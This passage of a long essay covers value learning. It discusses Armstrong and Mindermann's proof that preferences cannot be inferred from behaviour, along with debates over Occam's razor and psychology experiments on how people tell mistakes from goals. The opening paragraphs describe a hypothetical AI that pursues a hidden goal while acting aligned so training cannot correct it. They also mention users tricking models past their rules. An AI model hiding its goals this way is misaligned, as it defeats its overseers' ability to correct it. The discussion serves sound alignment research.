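A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers decide what training corrects. If half of the training examples reward the model for treating people well, training penalizes treating them badly as much as it penalizes chemistry mistakes. Training can also refine earlier lessons, for example by correcting a model that has learned never to lie and so tells a murderer where his victim is hiding.

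The defender answered by imagining a machine trained to fill the universe with diamonds. Suppose it acquires a different goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, and believes that producing diamonds for now is the best way to achieve it. It would behave exactly like a machine with the intended goal, so training would have nothing to correct. Training on behaviour therefore has the same ambiguity as inference from behaviour. The two of them disagreed about whether training is likely to produce such a machine, and the example shows only that one is possible.

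Several commenters doubted that the line between predicting and preferring was clear in existing models. One asked for evidence that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but not robustly, since users can still trick them into ignoring their rules. On that view, the important question is whether models will still care when they are more capable and run for longer with less supervision.

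Training on human text may help with motives as well as with knowledge. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that current models have to learn very early in training what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". Those concepts are then available when later training shapes the model's behaviour, although a model can know what honesty means without being motivated to be honest. Yudkowsky and Soares have since argued that partial success would not be enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares a superintelligent machine with conservationists who value nature but would still remove the parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children. A machine with a few humanlike drives might likewise keep a version of humanity, after changing whatever it found unpleasant about people.

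## Whether learning from human text gets around the proof

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can use people's behaviour alone to work out what they want. Writing is behaviour, so a language model trained only on writing learns only from behaviour. Yet Armstrong says that language models overcome the problem for human beings. Both claims can be true, because a model can learn what people say about each other's goals even if nobody has shown that what they say is right.

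### Writing is behaviour too

The policy of the man at the closed shop covers what he would do in every situation, including what he would tell his wife at home or type if asked about it online. His neighbour's policy includes explaining that "he wanted milk and forgot it was Sunday". Everything developers collect to train a model is a sample from policies like these. Theorem 1 holds for any policy, including one that contains every word a person would ever say. A man who dreaded milk but always acted against his own preferences would still say "I wanted milk", because his planner would reverse what he says as well as what he does.

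A commenter in one discussion of the proof hoped that people's statements would rule out such readings. For example, people say they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational, which seems to show directly which part of their behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong answered that such a claim is a speech act, and that an observer still has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth.

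Suppose a hundred people read about the man's walk and 92 of them write that he wanted milk. A model that predicts this figure has learned how people describe each other, and anyone can check the prediction by asking another hundred readers. Concluding that the man did want milk requires the normative assumption that people are usually right about each other's wants. More text cannot establish this, because a model built on the opposite assumption, that people usually get each other's wants backwards, would also predict 92.

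Armstrong imagined a superintelligence that had all of Wikipedia and all social science research and could still conclude that people are fully rational. It could treat every published explanation of human error as something a rational author had wanted to write.

In practice, people add the rule without noticing. Armstrong's essay *Is my result wrong* describes programmers building a detector for clickbait, meaning articles that people are likely to click on but would not want to read. The programmers collect examples, train the detector and adjust its settings until the results look decent. They have to judge which articles belong in the collection and which results look decent, using their own sense of what other people want. Armstrong has no objection to this, but he expects such a detector to work poorly on unfamiliar material, because the programmers' sense of other people is reliable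 only in typical situations. The people who rate a language model's answers add their judgements in much the same way.

One of Armstrong's readers thought that labelled examples might be enough to learn what humans want. A new factory worker who often hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping" will learn roughly what the word means by connecting it with a certain noise, a loose belt or a gear out of place. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, then other wants, and eventually "want" in general. As the reader accepted, this doesn't contradict the proof, because whoever labels the examples can already tell when a person wants a walk. Human writing contains a vast number of such labels, so a language model is well placed to learn the concept of wanting.

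Some people find it so obvious that we are mostly right about each other that they don't count it as an assumption. Armstrong says in *Is my result wrong* that he has had several such disagreements. He says that the conclusion doesn't follow without the assumption, and the other person replies that the assumption is obviously true, so the conclusion is true. Since he intends to make the assumption anyway, he thinks little disagreement remains.

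### An assumption in thirteen words

Armstrong restates the proof in terms of information in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's whole policy, so recovering them from the policy requires information from another source. Elsewhere he estimates that two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, would be enough to exclude the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent readings, but other readings almost as bad would take their place. An observer who kept excluding them would eventually have specified the right answer by hand.

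The essay suggests a way to avoid writing all this out. If a machine already understood human concepts, its designers might only have to tell it to "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true". The instruction can be short because it refers to a large body of research instead of restating it. The superintelligence that thought everyone was rational had the research too, but nobody had told it to take the research as true.

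A commenter doubted the premise because human behaviour also contains much information unrelated to beliefs or preferences. The reply was that "people are always fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. The reply presented this as fact, but Armstrong and Mindermann published it only as a conjecture.

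Another commenter raised a more serious doubt by asking whether Armstrong, himself an intelligence that understands human concepts, could distil the right assumptions from a collection of psychology research. The reply, apparently Armstrong's, was "No", although he expected this approach to come much closer than others and thought someone might refine it until it was correct. His answer would matter less if the machine never had to state the assumptions. People can tell that a friend is angry without being able to explain how, and a language model might apply what psychologists know to a new case without being able to list the rules.

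A commenter on *Is my result wrong* proposed an even shorter assumption by comparing a person's values to the files on a hard disk. Someone who simulated every particle in a computer could predict its behavior without the idea of a file, and the commenter thought that Armstrong's proof could be slightly reworded to prove that computers have no files. Yet "files are what you see when you click on the file viewer" is a useful, if imperfect, definition. The matching rule for people is that their actions serve their values better than most of the other actions they could have taken. This resembles Russell's minimal rationality. The commenter admitted that someone still has to say which actions were possible.

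### What the assumption costs in bits

If a short instruction is enough, Conjecture 9 looks less secure. One argument for the conjecture is that the sensible decomposition contains information the policy lacks, such as the size of each mistake. But the policy includes what people would say if asked how large a mistake was. A program could therefore consist of the policy plus a short routine that asks the policy such questions and builds a planner and a reward function from the answers.

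Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss a routine like this, so what follows is an inference from their definitions, with invented lengths:

| Decomposition | What its program contains | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | The policy, and an instruction to ignore rewards | 10,000,000,300 |
| Sensible | The policy, and a routine that takes people's verdicts as true | 10,000,010,000 |
| Sensible, with signs reversed | The same program, with minus signs added | 10,000,010,100 |

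With these figures, the sensible decomposition is only about a millionth longer than the indifferent one. The conjecture could still be literally true, because Armstrong and Mindermann count two programs as comparable only if their lengths differ by no more than the length of a few basic operations, perhaps a few hundred bits. But a sensible account of a person would no longer require much information beyond what the person does.

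Armstrong and Mindermann explain why one cannot "simply" use people's assessments of their own rationality. These assessments vary with the person's history and with how the question is presented. Any particular routine is therefore arbitrary, but it can still be short. It takes 33 bits to pick one person out of eight billion, and 20 more to pick one wording out of a million. The larger problem is that the assessments may be bad. If they were wrong about a million situations and each correction took 20 bits, the sensible decomposition would be 20 million bits longer, and the conjecture would look much safer.

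Even if the verdicts were good, a preference for simplicity would not select the sensible decomposition. The sensible decomposition in the table is 9,700 bits longer than the indifferent one, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so its prior is lower by a factor of 2^9,700. Many bad assumptions are also just as short as the good one. A routine could reverse people's verdicts, or learn what people want from advertisements or horoscopes, and each would produce a different reward function. A short assumption helps designers who know which one they want, but a search for the shortest program would not favor it over equally short alternatives.

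### Kokotajlo's defence of Occam's razor

The table is based on the assumption that the shortest program for a person's policy does not already contain the person's goals and errors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, questioned this assumption in a reply to the proof. He calls the alternative the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which says that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be the sensible pair plus some extra code.

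Kokotajlo argues that none of the reasons for Conjecture 9 count against this possibility. The sensible pair is complicated, but the simplest way to generate complicated behaviour may be complicated too. The pair also contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy. He compares this to a long row of nines. A description that gives the number of digits is shorter than the row, even though it contains information the row doesn't, such as how to spell "digits". Finally, people have failed for many years to find a simple theory of human rationality, but he doesn't count this as evidence against the possibility, because physicists haven't finished their theory either.

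He also thinks the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. One degenerate pair has an empty void as its initial conditions and a single law, under which E then happens. Another has all of E in its initial conditions and laws that do nothing. Both are barely longer than the shortest pair, for the same reason as in the human case.

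An AI scientist that adopted the void would be dangerous. If someone asked it whether any missiles would have flown had the nuclear launch codes been on the internet, it would change the initial conditions, keep the law the same and answer that history would have gone exactly as it did. Kokotajlo expects most philosophers of science to reject this argument against Occam's razor in physics, even if they agree with its conclusion, and he sees no reason to accept the same argument about people.

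Several commenters thought the two cases were different. One said that physicists who only want predictions can use any pair that generates E, whereas a machine that serves people needs the right reward function. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, as in the launch codes example. The same commenter then suggested that a good predictor could answer such questions without separating laws from conditions, for example if someone gave it a video of a person posting the codes and asked what came next.

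Another commenter pointed out what may be the most important difference. Physicists see the same laws act on many different inputs, but an observer of a person sees only one policy and never sees the rewards. A physicist can drop a ball from one metre and then from two, changing the conditions while the law stays fixed. To do the same with the man, an observer would have to keep the man's planner fixed and change what he wants. But confirming that his wants had changed would require already knowing how to infer them from his behaviour.

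Another objection was that so many decompositions are about as simple as the right one that the chance of the right one being the simplest is close to zero. Kokotajlo replied that many of these rivals are the right theory with something added, so a search for the simplest theory would find the original first. This reply works well for most additions, but less well for the sign-flipped pair, because a slightly different programming language could make that pair shorter than the right one.

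Armstrong defended the conjecture with a comparison to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture representing the policy. Another unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed one representing the person's biases. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file containing both has to be larger. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes its conclusion, because under his hypothesis the shortest file for the policy would already be enough to produce both pictures. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy, but said that the claim needed support and that the lack of any known method was evidence against it.

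Language models might now provide some of that support. If a model trained only to predict text could judge people's mistakes well, that would suggest much of the information about biases is already present in what people do and say. It would not show that Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, because somebody would still have to instruct the machine to consult those judgements and treat them as correct.

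Kokotajlo suspects that Occam's razor is not enough. He expects better theories of the brain to describe many components that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass, and he thinks they might never settle it.

Kokotajlo also gives an example in which simplicity seems to help. A person claims to care about the poor but donates little, does so conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. Perhaps they do care, and each of these facts has its own excuse, or perhaps they want other people to think they care. The second explanation is much simpler, and he is inclined to accept it. But people would already find both explanations reasonable. The example leaves out the possibilities that the donor wants nothing at all, or hates to be admired and always fails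 to avoid it. Simplicity seems able to choose between the two explanations only because normative assumptions have already removed the others.

### What evolution can add

Theorem 1 concerns what an observer can learn from a policy, so evidence from outside the policy might help. One commenter on Kokotajlo's reply suggested that someone interpreting an alien mind could use facts about how the aliens probably evolved.

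Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea about people. Some researchers treat apparent errors as the best a mind can do with limited time and memory. A habit that looks irrational today may have worked well in our ancestors' environments, and an observer could use a theory of those environments to infer which planners people are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case." For example, a machine that made this assumption would conclude that a couple who use contraception are making a mistake.

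Evolution may still help explain where a tendency came from, such as why people find it hard to stop eating sweet things. But we can't tell from the history of the species whether someone eating a third slice of cake is giving in to temptation or enjoying a birthday.

### Reading Alice's code

Another possible source of evidence is what goes on inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this with the example of Alice, a poker player who may want Bob's money or may love him. Her call against him fits both motives. Seeing how she responds to his flirting on other evenings, or hearing what she tells her closest friends, would normally settle which one she has. But in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong points out that an agent could love Bob and still act in every situation exactly as if she wanted his money. We dismiss this agent because she does not fit our model of a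 human being.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore write out two short programs that Alice might be running. The card program estimates her chance of winning from the cards alone. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold would beat her, so the estimate is over 99.8 per cent, and the program calls because this is above one half. The Bob program estimates her chance from how confidently Bob has been playing. It gives a low figure, say 20 per cent, and calls because this is *below* one half. Alice calls either way, but she seems to be trying to win if she is running the card program and to lose if she is running the Bob program.

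These programs contain evidence that is missing from Alice's call. However, this reading relies on the names of the variables, and a brain has no such labels. The Bob program labels its figure as the probability that Alice wins. But if Alice thinks Bob looks confident only when he is bluffing, a low figure would be a sign that his hand is weak, and calling would be a way to take his money. The same code would then serve the opposite goal.

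In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers what would justify labelling a figure an estimate of Alice's chances. The label would be more reasonable if the figure moved in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his cards, or if it also rose when Alice had better cards.

Armstrong also gives a harder case from the word game Codenames, in which one player gives a clue and a teammate has to guess the word. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin", but Alice has a poor model of how he associates words and picks "New York" because it is on the coast. Her model also gets worse each time she learns from a mistake, so she might seem to be losing on purpose. Armstrong would still say that she is trying to win if this faulty model is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about what he will do. He argues that when a mind's parts are detailed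 enough and closely enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of them make sense. He suggests that for people, brain scans could partly play the role of the printed program.

This is a good reason to think that looking inside a person's head could narrow the possibilities a great deal. An observer would still need a rule for recognising a goal, and Armstrong proposes one in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and he assumes that what they want is built from these labels. He accepts that this assumption is normative. A commenter replied that a person who imagines a friend's point of view also has the friend's labels in their head, so a scanner would need to tell the two sets apart. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say that they could not do any of this within ten years,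 and Armstrong admitted that much of what he had said about neuroscience was closer to science fiction.

Armstrong's plan is to extract the assumptions people use to understand each other and give them to a machine. A more basic objection in the comments is that this is no easier than extracting people's preferences directly. Armstrong agreed, though he did not think either task was impossible. Language models may have changed this, because people have been writing down their judgements of each other for centuries, and a model can learn to reproduce those judgements without anyone having to find them in a brain.

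Brain scans might then be needed only to check whether people mean what they say. Armstrong expects that neuroscience could establish, for instance, that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias. The man at the closed shop might be embarrassed about forgetting the hours and tell his wife that he only wanted a walk. A good enough scan might reveal the lie, which his words alone would not.

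## How well people tell mistakes from goals, and where they disagree

Russell's argument from easy choices, Armstrong's use of people's models of each other and the hope that language models have learned to judge mistakes from text all depend on people being reasonably good at telling mistakes from goals. Psychologists have tested this ability in infants and adults, mostly with toys, cartoons and puzzles. In these tasks, people infer goals from failed actions from an early age, and they do so in broadly similar ways. They agree less when someone seems to want two incompatible things. It is much harder to find out whether their inferences are right.

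### What infants make of a failed attempt

Eighteen-month-olds can't explain what someone else wanted, but they readily copy what adults do with toys. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, used this habit to test whether they copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. He built five toys that no child could have seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough and a box that buzzed when someone pushed a recessed button with a stick.

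Meltzoff divided 40 children into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete the action with each toy. Another watched him try three times and fail, because his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell or the stick came down beside the button. He showed no disappointment in his words or face. A third group watched him handle the toys without attempting the action, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

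| What the children saw | Trials in which they completed the action |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% |
| The adult trying and failing | 80% |
| The adult handling the toy | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The children who saw only failures did as well as those who saw the action succeed, although nobody had shown them a dumbbell being pulled apart. They took about five seconds on average, compared with four for the children who had seen it done, so they don't seem to have found the answer by trial and error. Children also paid attention to the details of what the adult did. When he only handled the toys, for instance by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, nine children in ten copied at least one of these pointless movements.

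In a further experiment, 60 other children watched either a person or a mechanical device fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The device's pincers followed roughly the same path as the person's hands and slipped off in the same way. Of the children who watched the person, 60 per cent then pulled the dumbbell apart themselves, compared with only 10 per cent of those who watched the device. Since the movements were so similar, much of the difference probably came from what the children assumed about people but not about pincers. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which implies that movements alone cannot reveal a goal.

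Younger infants also treat accidents differently from intended actions, at least when an adult marks the difference. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult showed 20 infants a series of two-step actions that made something interesting happen, saying "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. The infants copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones. They may have been responding more to the adult's tone than to any understanding of what she meant to do.

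In *Unwilling Versus Unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) compared infants' reactions to an adult who failed to hand over a toy. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the infant with it or kept it to play with, and sometimes she was unable, and dropped it while trying to pass it over. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reacted more impatiently when she was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

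Children therefore begin to tell failures from goals before they can have learned much about either from conversation. But the adults in these experiments made simple slips in tasks that lasted a few seconds, with the likely goal within reach. Recognizing such slips is much easier than working out whether a mayor made a mistake by approving a ring road.

### One inference, step by step

Adults can infer that someone wants something that isn't there. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people short animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see from his office that the Korean truck is in the nearer spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese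 truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the animation, so they inferred both a desire and a false belief from his path.

A simplified calculation with invented probabilities shows how. Suppose he expected either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck in the far spot, all six rankings of the trucks were equally likely, and he acts on his preferences nine times in ten. He walks round the building with probability 0.9 if he prefers the truck he expects there to the Korean one, and 0.1 otherwise. When he sees the Lebanese truck, he turns back with probability 0.9 if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, and 0.1 otherwise.

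For each combination of ranking and expectation, the observer multiplies its probability beforehand by the probability of each action:

| His ranking | Truck he expected | Probability beforehand | Walks round | Turns back | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean first | Lebanese | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0150 | 10% |
| Korean first | Mexican | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0150 | 10% |
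| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 1/12 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 5% |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Mexican | 1/12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 1% |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Lebanese | 1/12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0075 | 5% |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Mexican | 1/12 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0675 | 47% |
| Korean last | Lebanese | 1/6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0150 | 10% |
| Korean last | Mexican | 1/6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0150 | 10% |

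Each percentage in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of all eight products, which is about 0.143. The percentages do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The probability of the explanation that people gave rises from one in twelve to 47 per cent. It ends up the most probable because it is the only explanation that makes both the walk and the return likely.

Baker and colleagues' model does the same thing with many more possibilities. For a single action, their formula is

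Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

Here A is the action, D the person's desires, S the situation and P what the person sees. B₀ is what they believed before looking, B₁ what they believe afterwards, and B stands for both. The right-hand side starts with how likely the action is, given the updated belief and the desires. It multiplies this by how likely that updated belief is, how likely the person was to see what they saw, and how plausible the original belief, desires and situation were before anyone acted.

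The formula needs a planner, and Baker and colleagues use a noisily rational one with a small penalty for each step. Suppose instead that the planner were reversed, so that the student usually walks round when he expects something *worse* than Korean food, and usually turns back when he prefers the Lebanese truck he has just seen. The 47 per cent in the table would then go to a student who likes Lebanese food best and Mexican food least, and who went looking for the Mexican truck because he dislikes its food. The arithmetic would be equally valid, but the result would contradict the viewers' ratings.

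Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs. Across 73 scenarios, the model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler model, in which the student always knew where the trucks were, reached 0.72 for desires and could not predict the belief ratings at all. People evidently allowed for the possibility that he was wrong about where the trucks were. But a rule based only on which way the student moved predicted beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77), though it did much worse on desires (0.62).

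These correlations compare the model with people's average ratings, so they are weak evidence that people agreed with each other. If half the viewers gave a truck the top rating of 7 and the other half gave it the bottom rating of 1, the average would be 4, the same as if everyone had given it a 4. Baker and colleagues also left five of their 78 scenarios out of the analysis because they did not fit the assumption that the student was rational. That was reasonable for their purposes, but those five might have been the most informative about how people handle irrational behaviour.

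### Temptation, bad plans and a misspelled pear

People go wrong by giving in to temptation as well as by holding false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tested whether observers take temptation into account.

They modelled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over a short delay and more gently after that. A simple version divides the reward by one plus the number of days of waiting. So $100 today is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth 55, and you take the $100. If both dates are 30 days later, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so you plan to wait for the larger sum, but on day 30 you change your mind and take the $100.

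In the cartoons, a character looks for a place to eat in a small town where the shortest route to a vegetarian café runs past a doughnut shop. A character who doesn't foresee that he will change his mind at the shop takes the short route and ends up with a doughnut, while one who does foresee it takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Evans and colleagues showed these routes to 120 people, who had already seen evidence that the character preferred the café and knew that he was well informed about the town. The viewers rated four explanations, giving the highest ratings to the ideas that he gave in to temptation on the short route and took the long route to avoid it. Other explanations, such as wanting variety or liking long walks, scored lower.

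Viewers gave different explanations when they knew less about the character. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the short route in their own words, and 40 to explain the long one, giving them no evidence of what the character liked or knew. Some still mentioned temptation, but more said he preferred a particular shop or had a false belief. For example, he might not have known about a nearer doughnut shop, or might have headed for a noodle shop without realising it was closed. So people look for reasons behind an odd route instead of calling it random, but they choose different reasons, and their choice depends on what they already know about the person.

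Finally, 50 people saw a character eat at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. Under a model that treats every mistake as random noise, these choices imply that he preferred doughnuts. But 27 of the viewers (54 per cent) said that he preferred the café, close to the 59 per cent probability from Evans and colleagues' own model. They take this as evidence that people consider more than what someone chooses most often, and it probably is. However, the viewers were almost evenly split. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95 per cent margin for a yes-or-no question put to 50 people is about 14, so the true majority could be on either side.

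Some viewers may also have chosen the café with little regard to the routes, because most people already think of doughnuts as a temptation and of vegetables as what a sensible person would rather eat. An experimenter could test this by swapping the two shops, so that the character passes a vegetarian café on the way to his doughnut. Fewer viewers would probably say that the vegetables had tempted him.

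People also make mistakes that involve neither temptation nor false belief, such as failing to plan ahead, dropping things and misspelling words. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modeled an agent that makes all of these mistakes. The agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on this partial plan and then plans again. It occasionally does something it had not planned, and in one version it can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

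One test compared the model with 18 people who watched a player search a maze for one of three gems. Each key opens only one door. In one animation, the player opens a door on the way to the red gem without first collecting two more keys, and gets stuck at the next door. Viewers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would never reach it. A model based on noisy rationality could not account for a player who plans badly, so at that moment it became less confident of the red gem and shifted towards a yellow one, the only gem the player could still reach without a key.

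In another test, 27 people watched a character build words out of lettered blocks and guessed each intended word from a list of five. When the character stacked "paer", viewers took it for a misspelling of "pear". The model based on noisy rationality rated "reap" more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Alanqary and colleagues' full model had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human judgements in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. But a model that assumed noisy rationality also did well with the blocks when a bad plan added only a move or two, since a short detour looks much like a random slip. That assumption seems to fail mainly when an error takes someone a long way in the wrong direction.

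After each of their last two animations, viewers also said whether the character had made a mistake. They were always right when there was no mistake. When there was one, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze and 70 per cent with the blocks. They correctly identified mistakes in carrying out an action only 20 per cent of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake. If so, what people write about each other's mistakes may be a poor record of how they allow for those mistakes when inferring goals, which matters for the idea that language models can learn the skill from text.

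### Agreement without an answer key

All these correlations compare people's judgements with a model that researchers tuned to fit those judgements. They don't compare the judgements with what the person being judged wanted, because no independent record of that exists. Ying and colleagues gave the same reason for testing LIRAS against human judgements.

Meltzoff's experiment illustrates the difficulty. As Meltzoff points out in a footnote, the adult was an accomplice who only pretended to try to pull the dumbbell apart. He let his hand slip on purpose, so the children who pulled the toy apart had, strictly speaking, misread his intention. We still say they understood him, because they recognised the goal he was acting out. The experiment therefore shows that children interpret a performance much as adults do.

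The "true goal" in Alanqary and colleagues' experiments is the goal they chose for each animated character. Viewers earned points according to how much probability they assigned to that goal, and were paid a dollar for every ten points. The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension questions or scored too few points, 2 of 20 in the maze test and 5 of 32 in the blocks test. They needed some way to exclude careless participants, but the points cutoff could also exclude a careful viewer who consistently read the animations differently. The reported agreement may therefore be slightly too high.

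Suppose nine in ten viewers say that the player in the maze wants the red gem. Then 90 per cent of viewers are right if the designers gave the player that goal, but only 10 per cent are right if the designers had in mind a player who wanted the yellow gem and moved towards the red one by mistake. The animation, the viewers' answers and their correlation with the model are the same in both cases.

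A researcher could run a fairer test by giving a computer character a goal, letting it make its own errors and comparing viewers' guesses with that goal. But a good result would show only that viewers can identify a goal despite the kinds of errors that programmers think of. To apply the result to real people, the researcher would have to assume that they make similar errors.

Evans and colleagues knew that they were taking human judgement on trust. In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a summary of the project for the Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) explains that they treated people as a "gold standard" because the available algorithms were so primitive, and only for simple, everyday situations. Evans and colleagues list finding alternatives to this standard as a priority for later work. The standard makes sense for a program that infers that the man at the closed shop wanted a walk, because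 almost anyone would judge his goal better, but it could not expose errors that people share.

### Checking guesses against the person's own word

Asking the person is one partial check. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand someone better when told to take that person's perspective. The tasks ranged from reading emotions in a stranger's face to predicting what a spouse would like to do. The instruction did not make people more accurate, as Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* recounts, but talking to the other person did.

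*Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people perceive minds, similarly concludes that the most widely effective way to understand someone's mind is to ask them instead of inferring. Changing how observers infer, such as by having them pay more attention to behaviour, is likely to help only in very specific circumstances. The review also reports that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method, so an observer's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

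The results from Eyal and colleagues suggest that thinking harder is a weak substitute for new information. The neighbour who saw the man rattle the shop door could spend all evening imagining himself in the man's place and still have only the same few facts and assumptions. The results don't show that people are hopeless at reading other people, because the study compared those who received an instruction with those who did not, and someone who already guesses well may gain nothing from being told to try. Most of the tests also concern feelings and tastes, not whether an action was a mistake.

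Asking also has limits, because researchers who score a guess against what someone says have to assume that people report their own wants correctly.

Economists have asked people about their mistakes more directly. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The same people then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had selected, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Many kept the rule and changed their choices.

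This is unusually good evidence of a mistake, because the person who made it identified it, with money at stake, rather than an observer. But the revised choices may not reflect what people want either, since some people may have changed their answers to avoid appearing inconsistent after learning that they had been. The experiment also did not ask anyone else to predict which choices people would take back. That would test theory of mind more directly, because observers would have to identify someone's mistakes before that person did.

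Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also worked on the maze and block experiments, and three co-authors including Carroll raise a deeper problem in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct their preferences, often when someone asks, from their values, the norms they accept and the reasons they can think of, so preferences are not the basic facts about what people want. Someone who has never considered moving abroad may have no view about it until a friend raises the subject, and might reach a different view if the friend began by mentioning the weather instead of the distance from home.

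If so, an observer's guess about this person cannot be right or wrong, because before the conversation there was nothing for it to match. The objection is weak in the milk example, because the man had a settled desire that explains why he went out. It is stronger for large decisions that people face once or twice in their lives, where an observer also has the least behaviour to go on.

### Explanations in Chicago and Mysore

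Armstrong's evolutionary account of why people agree about each other allows for differences between cultures, and Miller (1984) found some in *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation*. She asked adults and children in Chicago and in Mysore, in southern India, to describe and explain things that people they knew had done. American adults more often mentioned a person's general character, while Indian adults more often mentioned the circumstances, including the person's duties and relationships. Young children in the two places differed much less, which suggests that people learn these habits of explanation as they grow up.

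In one story, a lawyer is riding a motorcycle to court when his passenger falls and hits his head. The lawyer leaves him at a hospital and goes on to court without waiting to hear how serious the injury is. The passenger dies. An American explanation was that the lawyer was irresponsible or eager to succeed in his career. An Indian explanation was that he had a duty to be in court, and that the passenger might not have looked badly hurt.

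These answers divide the same behaviour differently between planner and reward function. In the American answer, the lawyer cared too little about his passenger, while in the Indian answer he may have cared a great deal but had an obligation elsewhere and a false belief about the injury. A machine designed to help him next time would give different help depending on which answer it used. Under the Indian answer, it would tell him how serious the injury was, but under the American answer, that information might make no difference to him.

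Miller's results do not show that Indians and Americans would disagree about the man at the closed shop, because people who tend to mention either duties or character when telling a story may still know about both. The comparison also covers two cities and is more than forty years old. Even so, it is hard to see how a machine could use "human judgement" as its standard in the lawyer's case without deciding whose judgement to use.

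People can also agree that someone made a mistake but disagree about how much that matters. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, told more than 300 people in ten societies stories about offences such as theft and violence, and asked them how bad the action was. Eight of the societies were small groups of farmers, herders or hunter-gatherers. The stories varied in whether the offender had acted on purpose. Intention affected people's judgments to some degree in every society, but it made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

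The stories said what the offender intended, so the listeners on Yasawa could tell accidents from deliberate acts, but they gave the distinction less weight when they judged the offence. This difference would mislead a machine that tried to learn from blame which actions people regard as mistakes. Mild blame for a serious harm is a fair sign of an accident in Los Angeles, but would be a much weaker sign on Yasawa.

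### When observers use their own values

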